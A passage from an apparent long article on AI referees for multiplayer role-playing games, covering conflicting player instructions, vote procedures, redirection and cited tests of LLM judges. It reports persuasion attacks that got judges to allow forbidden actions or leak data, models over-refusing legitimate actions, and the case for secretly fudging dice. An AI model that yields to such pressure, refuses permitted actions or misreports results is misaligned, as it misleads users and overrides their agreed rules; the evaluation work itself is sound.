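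The literal reading does the most harm when one player asks to end a scene and another asks to continue. Ben and Ana have the same rank, so the AI follows whichever of them typed last. If Ben types "please end this scene" and Ana then types "no, keep going", the scene continues. If Ben repeats his request, the scene stops until Ana objects again. A designer can prevent this by writing in the developer message that any player may stop a scene and only that player may restart it.

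OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted these results. Preferring later messages makes sense with one person, because someone who asks for a short answer and then a long one has probably changed their mind. That reason mostly disappears when the messages come from different people, since Chidi's message is no evidence that Dara has stopped being afraid of spiders.

Other parts of the Spec support this more sensible reading. If it's unclear whether a user is following up or changing the subject, OpenAI wants the model to assume, where plausible, that the earlier context still matters. The model should also consider the intent behind instructions and what everyone with a stake in the result would likely want, and resolve conflicts by looking at the overall purpose of the situation. Chidi wanted a scare and probably forgot the ban. A giant beetle would give him one without frightening Dara.

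The Spec's guidance for models that carry out long tasks, such as booking a trip, is a closer precedent. Such a model must first agree with the user on what it may do, and only "the original user or developer" can approve a change. If the same rule applied in the dungeon, Chidi could not lift a ban that Dara had asked for. But the guidance concerns spending money and deleting files, so it supports the ban only by analogy.

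Looking for intent works when players' intentions are compatible. If Ana wants her character to find the sword, Ben wants it to be a forgery, and both say so clearly, the model needs a separate rule about who decides.

### How models handle users who disagree

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on office tasks involving several people. They trace much of the models' difficulty with these tasks to training. The standard format for training conversations has a single user role, and developers usually reduce people's feedback to one score, so a model learns to satisfy one combined user.

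They describe the model's task as choosing, from the actions that a policy permits, the one that maximises a weighted sum of the users' interests:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is how good the action is for the first user, and w₁ is how much that user counts. Equal weights seem natural among four friends, but they would not protect Ben. If he loses 2 points when his ring is taken and the other three each gain 1 when Chidi gets it, the gains outweigh his loss by 3 to 2. The limit on permitted actions protects him instead, and the designer's third rule belongs in that limit.

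In the first of three tests, a model received requests from several employees at once, each with a stated level of authority. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asked to continue it. When requests conflicted, the one from the person with higher authority won. The model had to list the requests it accepted and then carry them out. Yang and colleagues scored the lists out of 100, penalising requests wrongly accepted or wrongly refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best with 97.3, and the small model Llama 3 8B scored 14.8.

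Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, but GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, mainly because it accepted fewer than half the requests it should have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9. A group whose platform changed models between sessions could therefore find its referee much stricter or looser.

Models sometimes chose the right requests but failed to carry them out, and nearly every model did this more often when users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 86 percent of requests correctly when the users agreed and 62 percent when they didn't. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 94 and 87 percent.

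The second test gave the model confidential information, such as salary data, that only some users had permission to see. Other users tried to talk the model into revealing it over several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for keeping the information from unauthorised users fell from 99 in its first response to 78 in its last. An AI game master that rejects Ana's sword at first may therefore allow it later in the session if she keeps pressing.

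GPT-5.2 made the opposite error. It leaked nothing, but it served authorised users properly only about 60 percent of the time. When Yang and colleagues reran the same cases without the other speakers, that figure rose to almost 100 percent. A referee with this weakness might refuse Ana an ordinary leap because Chidi had spent the evening trying to cheat.

The third test is the most like the dungeon game because it gives the users equal weight. The model had to find a meeting time that suited every required attendee, and to ask for details that people hadn't volunteered. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80 percent of cases. Weaker models sometimes failed by announcing agreement when one participant had explicitly objected, which in the game would mean reviving the companion over Ben's refusal.

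These results come from simulated users in invented offices. Authority was also easier to identify than it would be in a game, because the first test assigned everyone a rank and the second listed who could see what. No employee disputed what the group had agreed last week. Yang and colleagues think that in practice authority should come from explicit policies based on things like ownership and consent, rather than from a ranking by seniority, and that users should be able to contest a decision. Ben's claim to his ring is based on both ownership and consent.

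*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one user but came to involve other people. One problem it describes is that an assistant may treat someone else's speech as input from its main user. The review includes only studies that gave evidence or reasoning for some risk, so it can't show how often such problems occur.

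*GroupTravelBench* (2026) tests whether a model can plan a trip in a group chat. Simulated travellers speak only when the model addresses them or when a plan violates one of their strong preferences, so a model that doesn't ask what they want will miss most of their wishes. If those wishes are incompatible, the model may either ask one traveller to compromise or split the group into parallel trips. It loses points for splitting the group, because separate trips are easier to plan.

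An AI referee could also split the group. If Ben has stopped a fight that the others want to finish, the referee could continue it for them in a separate window and tell him only who survived. This would not settle the argument over the sword, because the players share one world and whether the sword is real or forged must be the same in both windows.

### A host

The simplest remedy is to put one person in charge. The developer message could name Dara as host and tell the model to accept rule changes only from her. Without that instruction, a host who types in the same chat as everyone else has the same authority as any other user.

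Models seem to do better when they deal with one person rather than several. Yang and colleagues reran their scheduling test on four models with a single organiser, who answered from the participants' calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 points, even though nobody's availability had changed.

As host, Dara would be ruling on her own request to get her companion back. A host who doesn't play would avoid this conflict of interest, but one of the four friends would have to give up playing. Also, if Dara missed a session, nobody could correct even an obvious misprint. No host should be able to override a player's request to stop.

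The model also has to recognise the host's authority when another player's character has a higher rank. In another version of the first test, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the people with the most junior job titles and told the models to go by authority, not title. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 64 percent. A model that tends to go by title might defer to Chidi because he plays a king, even though Dara, who plays a squire, is the host.

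### A recorded procedure

The developer message can instead set out how the rules change, such as by requiring all four players to confirm a change before it takes effect. Once they have, software adds the change to the developer message. The ban on spiders then has developer-level rather than user-level authority, so Chidi can't override it in the next message. A summary that the model writes in the chat would not be enough, because the model's own messages have no authority.

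Players are more equal under a procedure than under a host, but a procedure is slower, and someone has to build it. The model must also detect when a player is proposing a rule. If it starts a vote whenever Dara's character says something about the dead, the group will soon approve everything without reading it. OpenAI warns of the same problem with agents that ask for too many confirmations.

Writing down a procedure doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Yang and colleagues gave four models a list of everyone's identity and rank and explicit steps for resolving conflicts. In the 368 scenarios where users' requests conflicted, accuracy rose by 7 points for Qwen3 30B and fell by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance. It is therefore safer to have ordinary software count the votes and store the result, and use the model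 only to explain the proposal.

The model still has to use what is stored. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) points out that tests of group memory often ask who said what or which value is current. A referee could correctly answer that spiders are banned and still put a spider in the next room. GroupTravelBench requires the model to summarise the group's preferences and conflicts at regular intervals. If a referee listed the current rules at the start of each session, players could notice a missing one.

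### Names on messages

Software can easily attach the sender's name to every message, which makes other remedies possible. Without names, a model can't determine whether "I give Chidi my ring" came from Ben or from Chidi, and it can't count four different players' votes.

The name on each message must come from the player's account, because Chidi could otherwise type "Ben:" at the start of a line and give himself the ring. Even account names may not show who is speaking if Ana and Ben share a laptop. A group that wants to let players ban topics anonymously needs a separate form.

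But a model that knows who is speaking may still not know who should prevail. Yang and colleagues named the speaker of every request in their tests, and the models still did worse when users disagreed.

### Moves instead of instructions

A developer can also stop the model from treating what players type as instructions. The software would pass each line to the model as quoted text, with a developer instruction to treat it as a move and work out the result under the rules. "I find the king's sword" is then a claim for the referee to judge, as in CriticaLLM, where one model checks each move before another narrates it. The order of messages also matters less, because a move such as Chidi's line about the spider has no authority to cancel the ban.

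This is the best remedy for declared outcomes, but it also applies to what players say as themselves. "Please end this scene" would become a move, and the referee might have the jailer refuse. Ana could not ask for shorter descriptions, and Dara could not propose a rule. Players therefore need another way to speak to the referee, such as an X-card button for stopping and a separate box for anything else they want to say as themselves. Some people will type in the wrong box, especially when they are upset, so the developer message should also include an instruction to honour a request to stop wherever it appears.

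A dungeon with its own software can combine these measures, using moves for play, names from accounts and a stored list of rules that only a vote can change. Four friends playing in an ordinary chatbot have fewer options, because all their rules have only user-level authority. In ChatGPT, one of them could put the rules in the instructions of a custom version of the assistant, where they would outrank anything typed during play. That player would also become a kind of host, able to edit rules that the other three normally can't see.

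## Refusing, redirecting or letting the action fail

An AI referee that has decided not to accept "I leap it and find the king's sword" still has to write a reply. All four players will read it, and it will affect whether Ana tries the same thing again. The referee has five main options:

- Say no and give the rule: "You can't declare that you find the sword, because treasure here comes only from the treasure table."
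- Treat the claim as an attempt. Ana rolls for the leap, and if she lands safely, the referee rolls on the table to see what is there.
- Let her find a worthless copy with a tin blade and glass jewels.
- Grant the sword at a cost, such as waking the dead king, who wants it back.
- Ask the table. The referee pauses the story and asks all four players whether they want to set the treasure rule aside.

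Treating the claim as an attempt is usually best. Ana gets the leap and the search she was entitled to, and play continues. But if she doesn't know the treasure rule, she may think she was unlucky and declare a crown in the next room, so the referee should add a sentence explaining the rule. Refusing works better when a command contains nothing to attempt. No roll could settle "Ben hands me his ring", because only Ben decides what his character gives away.

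The worthless copy is a redirection because it overrules Ana within the story. It can be funny, and it gives the scene a way to continue. But Ana may not realise that a rule stopped her. If she mistakes the copy for a clue, the group could spend an evening looking for the forger.

Granting the sword with a penalty attached breaks the treasure rule and makes the whole group bear the penalty. Ben, who also wanted the sword, doesn't get it but still has to face the angry king. A penalty is fair if the rules or the group already let players accept one in exchange for a result. Asking the table makes sense when Ana seems to want a different rule, but if the referee did it after every declared outcome, players would learn that they can get a vote on anything by declaring it.

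### Planning a story around the player

Long before language models could run games, computer scientists worked on the related problem of how a program could tell a planned story while a player moved freely inside it. In *Managing interaction between users and agents in a multi-agent storytelling environment*, Riedl, Saretto and Young (2003) treated this as a planning problem, and their method became known as narrative mediation.

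The program first plans the whole story as a set of steps, including some it expects the player to take. It also records causal links. A causal link joins an earlier step to a later one through a fact that the earlier step makes true and the later step needs. Suppose the plan for Ana's dungeon contains these two steps:

- s₁: The jailer brings the king's steward to the cells alive.
- s₂: The steward tells the players the password to the inner gate.

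The link between s₁ and s₂ is the fact e, "the steward is alive in the cells". If Chidi shoots the steward between s₁ and s₂, e becomes false and the story can't continue as planned. If he waits until the steward has given the password, e no longer has to be true and the program can let the steward die.

When an action threatens a link, the program can accommodate the action by planning a new story from that point, perhaps one in which the steward had scratched the password on his cell wall. Or it can intervene by replacing the action with a failed version, so that Chidi's bowstring snaps. The program works out its alternative stories before play begins. Each of them contains links that the player could also break, so the number of stories grows quickly. Making some actions fail keeps that number manageable.

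These responses differ greatly for a referee. If Chidi needs 12 to hit and rolls 18, the arrow hits under the rules. If the game master then declared that the bowstring had snapped, it would be wrongly refusing the action and presenting the refusal as bad luck. The writing on the wall preserves both the story and the rules, including the rule that the dead stay dead. A language model can invent such a detail in seconds, so making a legal action fail is less justified than it was in the older programs.

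Narrative mediation also protects only what the story needs, so it would let Ana have any sword she liked as long as no later step depended on it. This mattered less in the older systems, where players chose from actions that programmers had defined and could not get a sword just by typing that they had one.

Later researchers found less visible ways to interfere. Fisher, Siler and Ware (2025) describe two extensions in *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*. One predicts what a player will do and removes the opportunity, and the other can rewrite anything the player hasn't yet observed. They warn that a player who notices an alteration may stop trusting everything else the system has led them to expect.

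Fisher and colleagues studied how people handle the same job by pairing students anonymously in a text game about a stolen crown. One student played an adventurer, and the other acted as GM with roughly the powers of a mediation program, including the power to make attacks and some thefts fail. They could communicate only through moves in the game. A failed theft sometimes changed the story's direction. In one session, the adventurer failed to take a guard's longsword, and the guard swung at him and missed. The adventurer ignored the warning, and the guard's next blow killed him.

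Players' sense of being free to make meaningful choices fell at some point in 13 of 29 completed sessions. Rejected actions sometimes caused this, but players often recovered quickly if they had another way forward. In two sessions, the drop seemed to result from the GM ignoring or undoing what the player had contributed. The study had only 25 participants, and these explanations come from reading individual sessions. Still, they suggest that a GM who refuses Ana's sword should make sure she has something else worth doing on the far side of the chasm.

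### From one prompt to two agents

In ChatRPG, a single-player game from Aalborg University in Denmark, a language model does this work. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025) compares the game's first two versions. The first sent OpenAI's GPT-4 a set of instructions, the whole conversation so far and the player's latest message, and used the reply to update the game. The second divided the work between two agents, which are models that can call programs as well as write text. The Narrator told the story and called programs to resolve fights, injuries and healing. The Archivist then updated the record of characters and places.

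Twelve people played both versions and rated each on 14 measures. The second version averaged higher on all of them. Jørgensen and colleagues count nine of the differences as statistically significant, though one is exactly at the usual threshold. Players felt much more capable in the second version and found its story more coherent. With so few players and so many measures, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

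Several players called the first version too permissive. One liked that characters in the second version would let him try things but were "not just going to accept anything". Another said the second version felt like being guided by a game master, whereas "in [v1] I am guiding the game master". But the second version changed the record-keeping, the fights and the prompts together, so we can't tell how much meeting resistance added to these players' enjoyment. Neither version had a component for rejecting moves, and both tended to accept actions that skipped or contradicted important events.

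### Five agents and six ways to redirect

The third version of ChatRPG, also from 2025, added that component. It runs a written adventure with five agents:

- The Scribe reads the adventure before play and turns it into a graph of story milestones. Each connection has conditions, such as whether the player has defeated the wolf.
- The Examiner judges each thing the player types as allowed, conditionally allowed or disallowed, and gives a reason. A conditionally allowed action usually ends in a failed attempt.
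- The Navigator marks milestones as reached when the player has met the conditions.
- The Narrator writes what happens, following the Examiner's verdict.
- The Archivist records changes to characters and places.

The system's documentation includes an example much like Ana's sword. A player writes, "I suddenly realize that I am talking to the king's brother." The Examiner searches the adventure, finds that the king is an only child, and rejects the claim.

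One weakness of the Examiner's instructions, however, is that they reward players for insisting. If a player persists with actions that could break the game, the Examiner may conditionally allow them and warn of harmful consequences.

The Aalborg researchers devised six strategies for redirecting a player and asked five experienced GMs to rank them. They then tested the GMs' three favourites, with flat denial as the baseline. The 12 participants played a 75-minute adventure about rats in a brewery. Afterwards, they returned to three scenes and tried to derail the story by getting around a puzzle, dealing with a giant spider in an unintended way, and mistreating a friendly wizard. They saw all four strategies in each scene and rated how appropriate each was, from −3 to 3.

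| Strategy | Example | GMs' average rank (1 is best) | Players' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard denial | "The door does not budge" | 5.0 | −2.03 |
| More information | A warning that orcs have taken the path | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| Illusion of choice | The same ogre waits in whichever corridor the player takes | 4.0 | not tested |
| Influence from another character | A companion asks whether this is wise, since the mayor trusted them to hurry | 2.4 | 1.94 |
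| Humour | A wizard jokes about the player's failed spell | 5.0 | not tested |
| Consequences in the world | A player who robs someone finds that others refuse to deal with them | 2.4 | 2.19 |

Players also chose a favourite strategy in each scene. Consequences received 18 of the 36 votes, influence from another character 10, more information 8, and hard denial none. Hard denial also had clearly the lowest ratings, while the ratings of the other three strategies were much closer together.

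This doesn't show that a referee should avoid saying no, because the hard denials in the test gave no reason. Players complained most about the lack of explanation, and one said that hearing "you can't" made her "want to do the bad thing more". CriticaLLM's explained refusals are closer to one that would tell Ana about the treasure table.

The winning strategy was also partly a refusal, because ChatRPG often showed players a vision of what would follow if they went ahead, then returned them to the moment before. One player liked it because "it still denies it, but I've had the experience". In Ana's case, the model could describe her lifting the sword and the dead king rising behind her, then return her to the near side of the chasm empty-handed. That might please Ana, but the other three players would have to read a scene that never happened, and they might be unsure whether the king was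 now awake. ChatRPG has only one player, so the study could not test how a group would react.

The system kept to its adventure in all 12 games. Each time, the player had to solve the puzzle before going on and eventually returned to the brewer who had hired them. But players felt less free than those who played the second version (2.03 against 2.67) and thought the story adapted less to their choices (1.83 against 2.27). They also rated the story as slightly less coherent, although the redesign was meant to make it more coherent. These comparisons are rough because the groups and adventures differed.

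One player "felt really forced to kill the spider" and looked for another way but found none. Most players accepted such moments because they had chosen to play a written adventure. Ana's group made a different agreement when it accepted three rules and added a fourth. That agreement entitles the referee to stop Ana from declaring that she has the sword, but not to make her kill a spider, even if the group allowed spiders in the game.

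### Altered dice and movable ogres

Many GMs roll dice behind a screen, and some occasionally report a different result from the one they rolled, which players call fudging. A GM who has made a monster too strong might turn its killing blow into a miss so that Ben doesn't lose his character to her mistake. A program does much the same when it makes Chidi's bowstring snap after a successful roll.

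The illusion of choice is the usual example of a forced plot, which leads to the same place whatever the players do. Players call it the quantum ogre because the ogre has no definite location until they pick a corridor. GMs disagree about it, and the five GMs the Aalborg researchers consulted ranked it anywhere from second place to last place.

The case for hiding such steering is that seeing it spoils the game. If the GM announces that she is sparing Ben, his narrow escape no longer feels like one. A player absorbed in the story doesn't want to hear that the monster had the wrong statistics. A GM who spent Sunday preparing the ogre also has good reason to want the players to meet it, and they may enjoy the fight just as much if they don't know it was unavoidable.

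The case against secret steering is that players can't consent to or contest what they don't know about. Suppose the referee tells Ana that she needs 15 to clear the chasm, a 30 percent chance, but secretly turns half of all failures into successes, so her real chance is 65 percent. If she turns back, or uses up a rare potion to improve her odds, she is acting on false information. Dara might likewise spend her last scouting spell to decide between two corridors that both lead to the ogre. Suits's obstacles also stop being obstacles if the referee removes them whenever a player is about to fail.

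Some researchers are frank about how much control is involved. Riedl, Stern and colleagues define an experience manager, any program that steers an interactive story, as an agent that "manipulates a virtual world to coerce" what the participant experiences.

Separating secrets from false reports makes much of the dispute easier to resolve. Players expect the GM to hide where the traps are, and they expect innkeepers in the story to lie. Poker players likewise accept hidden cards, but they would object if the dealer changed a card after the betting. A GM who says "you rolled 14" when the die shows 17 has made a false statement about the real world, and the players rely on the real roll to decide what happened in the imagined one.

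Players can also agree to some steering in advance. Before the first session, Ana's group could allow the referee to move monsters that nobody has found any sign of. They would know the policy without hearing about each use of it. The referee could put the ogre in either corridor until Dara cast her scouting spell, but after that the ogre would have to stay where the spell showed it.

The usual excuses for secretly fudging results are weaker for an AI than for a human GM, though some would let an AI fudge as a good human GM does, because players judge an evening by whether they enjoyed it. An AI has no hours of preparation to protect, and because it tends to give in to insistent players, it would probably fudge more for them than for others.

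An AI referee should therefore never misreport a roll or secretly change a number it has announced. Ordinary software can roll the dice and show everyone the result. A designer who wants a more forgiving game can add a rule that everyone knows about, such as one reroll per player per session. The referee can still keep the game's secrets during play, and the players could read a log of its rulings when the adventure ends.

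The worthless copy of the sword passes this test only if Ana knows the treasure rule. If she doesn't, the referee can keep the copy and add a short note outside the story that declaring treasure doesn't work in this dungeon.

### When the model plays the player's character

A model can also take too much control by deciding what the player's character does. In the first version of ChatRPG, characters sometimes stumbled or hurt themselves when the system could not identify a target for an attack. One player told Jørgensen and colleagues, "Listen, I'm just kicking a ball!" after he tried to kick one and read that his character had tripped.

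A failed roll, such as the one for Ana's leap, can fairly result in a fall, but not in a decision by her character. If the model writes that Ana, ashamed of her greed, leaves the sword behind, it has overruled her by changing what her character wants. The group's rule against speaking for another player's character should also apply to the referee.

The third version of ChatRPG gave its Narrator the opposite instruction, allowing it to have the player "say and do anything" that was in character. Some of its redirections did this too. When the system offered more information, it could describe the character having second thoughts. One participant liked this "moment of clarity", but another found a similar inner voice unnatural. A referee can usually give the same warning without describing the character's thoughts. For example, it can tell Ana that the ledge is crumbling and let her decide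 whether to be afraid.

Models also make the reverse mistake of leaving the GM's job to the player. In *LLMs as a GM*, a discussion on the EN World forum, a player who had completed seven sessions of about two hours each said this had happened in every one. When his characters opened a door, the model would prompt him to say what they found. He pasted in a prepared reminder that the GM controls the environment and the player controls only the character's actions. This worked, but the mistake could return an hour later. Another contributor also had trouble keeping the two roles separate, and found that clear standing instructions and a better choice of model helped more than repeated reprimands.

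If the model asks Ana, "What do you find on the far side?" and she answers "the king's sword", it may be unable to rule fairly, because she has only done what it asked. The model should admit that it was wrong to ask and roll on the treasure table. A better solution could be for software to check the model's replies before the players see them, both for questions like this one and for decisions made on a player's behalf. ChatRPG's Examiner doesn't do this, because it checks only what the player types.

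## What tests show about AI referees, and what a multiplayer test would need

Berlaimont and colleagues had nine experienced role-players test CriticaLLM, the system in which one model judges what players type and another tells the story. They played short three-room adventures, with a boss to defeat in the last room, and then filled in a questionnaire. *Large Language Models as RPG Game Masters* (Vanwichelen and Berlaimont, 2025), the master's thesis behind the system, lists some of the judge's rules. Players could open a chest only if they stood next to it and a door only if they had a key. They also could not ask questions, a rule that could have blocked Ben if he had typed "can we end this scene?"

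The judge refused something from all nine players, although most of them were playing fairly. Their other answers were mixed:

| Question | No | Rather no | Rather yes | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the refusals legitimate? | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Was it easy to get round the checks? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Did the checks help immersion? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Did the game understand what players intended? | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
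| Did players' choices affect the story? | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Six players thought the refusals were rather legitimate, but none said so without qualification. Six found the checks easy or rather easy to get round. Six also felt that their choices had little or no effect, though the refusals may not be the main reason. Berlaimont and colleagues blame the narrator's short memory of the game and the conflict between protecting the original plot and adapting it to the players.

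Some refusals were plainly wrong. When a player shot an arrow at a ghost, the judge rejected the action because ghosts "are not physical beings". Andariel (2026), in *Une IA peut-elle vraiment devenir maître de jeu ?*, an article for a French-language games magazine, writes that any human GM would have allowed the shot, even if the arrow then passed through the ghost. The judge treated a shot that might have no effect as one the player couldn't attempt. In another game, the judge refused to let a female character leave the group and explore, on the grounds that "it is not recommended that she explores the dungeon alone", but accepted the same action from a male character.

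A wrongful refusal can also stop a game. One player chose a *Star Wars* theme, and the narrator put an enemy spaceship in the dungeon. The judge then rejected every sword attack on the ship because a sword could not damage it. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont report that some players got stuck because the judge rejected everything they tried.

These results come from few players and old models. The thesis contains the same survey, so the games took place no later than the 2024–2025 academic year. They used models such as GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemma 2, which were small even then. Andariel also notes that no human GM ran the same dungeons, so we can't tell how many refusals these players would have accepted from one.

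In *Exploring the Potential of LLM-based Agents as Dungeon Masters*, Sakellaridis (2024) compared a version of ChatGPT with a human GM. He trained the model further on transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which voice actors play D&D, and gave it a published adventure for beginners. Seven people played with the model, and three others played the same adventure with the human GM. The human GM's players felt slightly more competent (4.40 against 4.06), while the model's players felt more immersed (4.13 against 3.35). Three of the seven felt that the model had forced them down a particular path, and three felt that their characters were never in danger. The human GM's players rated the challenge just as low, so the adventure itself may have been too easy, though three people are too few to settle this. Sakellaridis did not measure how well either GM kept to the rules.

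### Talking the judge into it

Berlaimont and colleagues measured how easily players could persuade their judge to break a rule. They took situations from the game and chose actions that the rules forbade, such as opening a chest from two squares away. They then rewrote the requests using eleven kinds of persuasion, including begging, flattery, claims of urgency, citing a D&D manual that supposedly allowed the action, and telling the model to add a field marking the action as valid. For each kind, they wrote ten prompts and sent each one to the judge 20 times.

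The thesis reports how often each model allowed the forbidden action:

| Model acting as judge | Forbidden actions allowed |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.6% |
| Mistral Small | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 21.9% |

Llama 3.3 was the easiest of the four models to persuade, although it had by far the most parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and models with more of them are usually more capable.

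Begging almost never worked. Rewording the same action worked best, succeeding 25 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the model. For example, one player replaced "I open the door" with "I activate the access mechanism to the next room". A judge that accepts this has probably failed to recognise the action rather than given in to the player. Ordinary software could prevent this by checking for a key whenever a door is about to open, however the player phrased the request.

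The figures for individual kinds of persuasion are rough. Several are exactly a third, which is impossible with 200 answers, so the researchers must have counted fewer. Also, not every prompt was clearly an attempt to cheat. In one, a player says that an experienced thief knows how to open simple locks without tools. CriticaLLM's rules required a key, but many GMs would treat this as a reasonable attempt and call for a roll.

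### Why both errors count

The persuasion test used only forbidden actions, so a judge that refused everything would have scored perfectly, even though it would have made the game unplayable. A test therefore has to measure wrongful refusals as well as wrongful permissions.

Suppose players give a referee 1,000 commands, of which 100 break a rule. (These figures are invented.) The referee catches 90 percent of the forbidden commands and wrongly refuses 10 percent of the others:

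| | Referee refuses | Referee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 commands that break a rule | 90 | 10 |
| 900 commands that don't | 90 | 810 |

The referee catches 90 of the 100 cheating commands, but half of its 180 refusals are wrong. It rules correctly on 900 of the 1,000 commands, the same number as a referee that never refused anything.

More generally, let p be the share of commands that break a rule, c the share of those that the referee catches, and w the share of permitted commands that it wrongly refuses. The share of its refusals that are correct is then

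pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

If players are more honest and only 20 commands in 1,000 break a rule, the same referee correctly refuses 18 and wrongly refuses 98, so about five refusals in six are wrong. In a group of friends who mostly play fairly, wrongful refusals may therefore spoil the game more than missed violations. If w were reduced to 1 percent and 100 of the 1,000 commands were forbidden, the referee would make 90 correct refusals and only 9 wrong ones.

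Current models differ on this too. In the office test by Yang and colleagues, a model guards confidential information. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping information from people without permission, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 98.1. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 60.4 for helping people who did have permission, compared with 92.9 for GLM-5.3.

### Rolls that players avoided

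*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of rule-keeping in a role-playing game. It used 22 models as referees for a horror game about investigators. Each model read a description of the situation and the player's statement, then decided whether the action needed a roll. The test counted errors in both directions. If a model waived a required roll, the player succeeded without earning it, which is a wrongful permission. The opposite error, demanding a needless roll, is milder than a refusal because the player may still succeed.

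Three language models wrote the 5,376 cases, and people with long experience of the game checked them. Each situation appeared with four different wordings:

- A plain attempt: "I try to climb the wall."
- A claim of expertise: "As an expert, I easily scale the surface."
- An irrelevant reason: "Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty."
- A version that plays down the risk and often declares success: "I quickly hop over the wall and succeed."

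The table gives the percentage of required rolls that some of the newer models waived.

| Model | Plain attempt | Claimed expertise | Irrelevant reason | Risk played down | All wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.1 | 4.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.0 | 5.3 | 18.0 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
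| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 19.5 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 19.0 | 43.1 | 14.3 | 21.2 |
| Average of all 22 models | 3.6 | 9.6 | 17.1 | 6.8 | 9.3 |

Irrelevant reasons were by far the most effective. Ana's claim to the king's sword most resembles the last wording, which models usually rejected. Her argument that a rope makes her confident enough to run faster would be more likely to succeed, because it gives the model something that sounds like a ruling. Newer models were not always stricter. GPT-5.4 waived more rolls than GPT-5, released seven months earlier, although GPT-5.5 waived fewer than either.

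The models leaned strongly towards leniency, demanding a needless roll in only 0.08 percent of the cases that didn't require one. But this doesn't show that they rarely refuse legitimate actions, because those 768 cases were all routine and free of risk. None was as awkward as shooting an arrow at a ghost. Chen and colleagues also left out 43 cases that Claude models declined to judge. Most involved the Medicine skill, so a player trying to treat a friend's wound in one of these cases would have received no ruling.

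The overall failure rate is misleading because six sevenths of the test cases required a roll. A referee that demanded a roll in every case would have failed only 14.3 percent of the time, less often than four of the 22 models, including GPT-5.4 at 18.2 percent. But that referee would also make players roll for simple actions, such as walking across an empty room.

Results also depend on who writes the cases. Models failed on 17 percent of Gemini's cases and 2 percent of GPT-5.4's. Some of Gemini's situations were harder even when the player made a plain attempt, so persuasive wording doesn't explain the whole gap. A group whose players argue differently from either model could get quite different results.

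### Pressure that lasts all evening

Each case in the Call of Cthulhu test was a single ruling, but Ana can ask again. In Yang and colleagues' office test, Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting confidential information fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Some users in that test falsely claimed authorisation or played a role to get information, much as a player might falsely claim that the group had agreed to a rule change.

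A model that gives way late in a session may still remember the rule. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), seven models developed research proposals that had to satisfy fixed requirements, while a user repeatedly pressed for improvements. The models restated the requirements almost perfectly when the researchers asked, even as their proposals stopped meeting them. Writing research proposals is not refereeing, but if a model can recite that treasure comes only from the table while handing Ana a sword, repeating the rule in its instructions may not help.

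*Jagged Judges* (2026) describes a useful way to measure this kind of weakness in models that judge other texts. One version applies a single kind of pressure for ten turns, another mixes the kinds, and a third uses a persuader that reads the whole conversation and adapts. The method also separates changed judgments that correct an error from those that introduce one. A referee needs the same distinction, because a player who keeps objecting may be right, as Ana would be about the misprinted 25.

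### A test for four players

None of these role-playing tests measured how a referee rules when players in a shared game want different things. Yang and colleagues tested conflicts between users, but in offices where the instructions specified each person's rank or permissions. A multiplayer test would need equally clear instructions about who can decide what. Otherwise, it might mark a referee wrong for reviving Dara's companion after a majority vote, merely because the test's author preferred unanimity.

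For Ana's group, the instructions could say that the designer's three rules stand unless all four players vote to change them, that each player controls their own character and possessions, and that anyone may stop a scene. Each test case would also include a log of what the players had agreed to. The test could then use pairs of cases that differ in one respect:

| What differs | First case | Second case | Correct rulings |
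|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Dara announces that the dead can be revived, but nobody has voted | She types the same words after all four have voted for it | The companion stays dead in the first case and can return in the second |
| The player's description | A male character goes exploring alone | A female character does the same | The same ruling in both cases |
| Pressure | Ana claims the sword in her first message | She claims it after ten rounds of pleading | No sword unless the treasure table yields it |
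| An objection | Ben objects to Ana's leap | Ben objects when Chidi says "Ben hands me his ring" | Ana may try the leap, but Ben keeps the ring |
| A request to stop | Ben asks as himself to end the scene | His character begs a jailer to end it | Play stops in the first case and continues in the second |

A referee should score a point only if it gets both cases in a pair right, so that it can't do well by being generally strict or lenient. A referee that always refuses to change a rule will get half of the individual consent cases right but none of the pairs. One that guesses at random between two rulings will get about a quarter of the pairs right.

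The consent cases should include some that are harder than a missing vote. Dara might say that everyone agreed last week when the log shows that Ben voted no. Three players might have voted for the change while Chidi was away. Ben might have agreed in a private message to lend Chidi his ring for one fight. Chidi could then use it during that fight but couldn't sell it afterwards.

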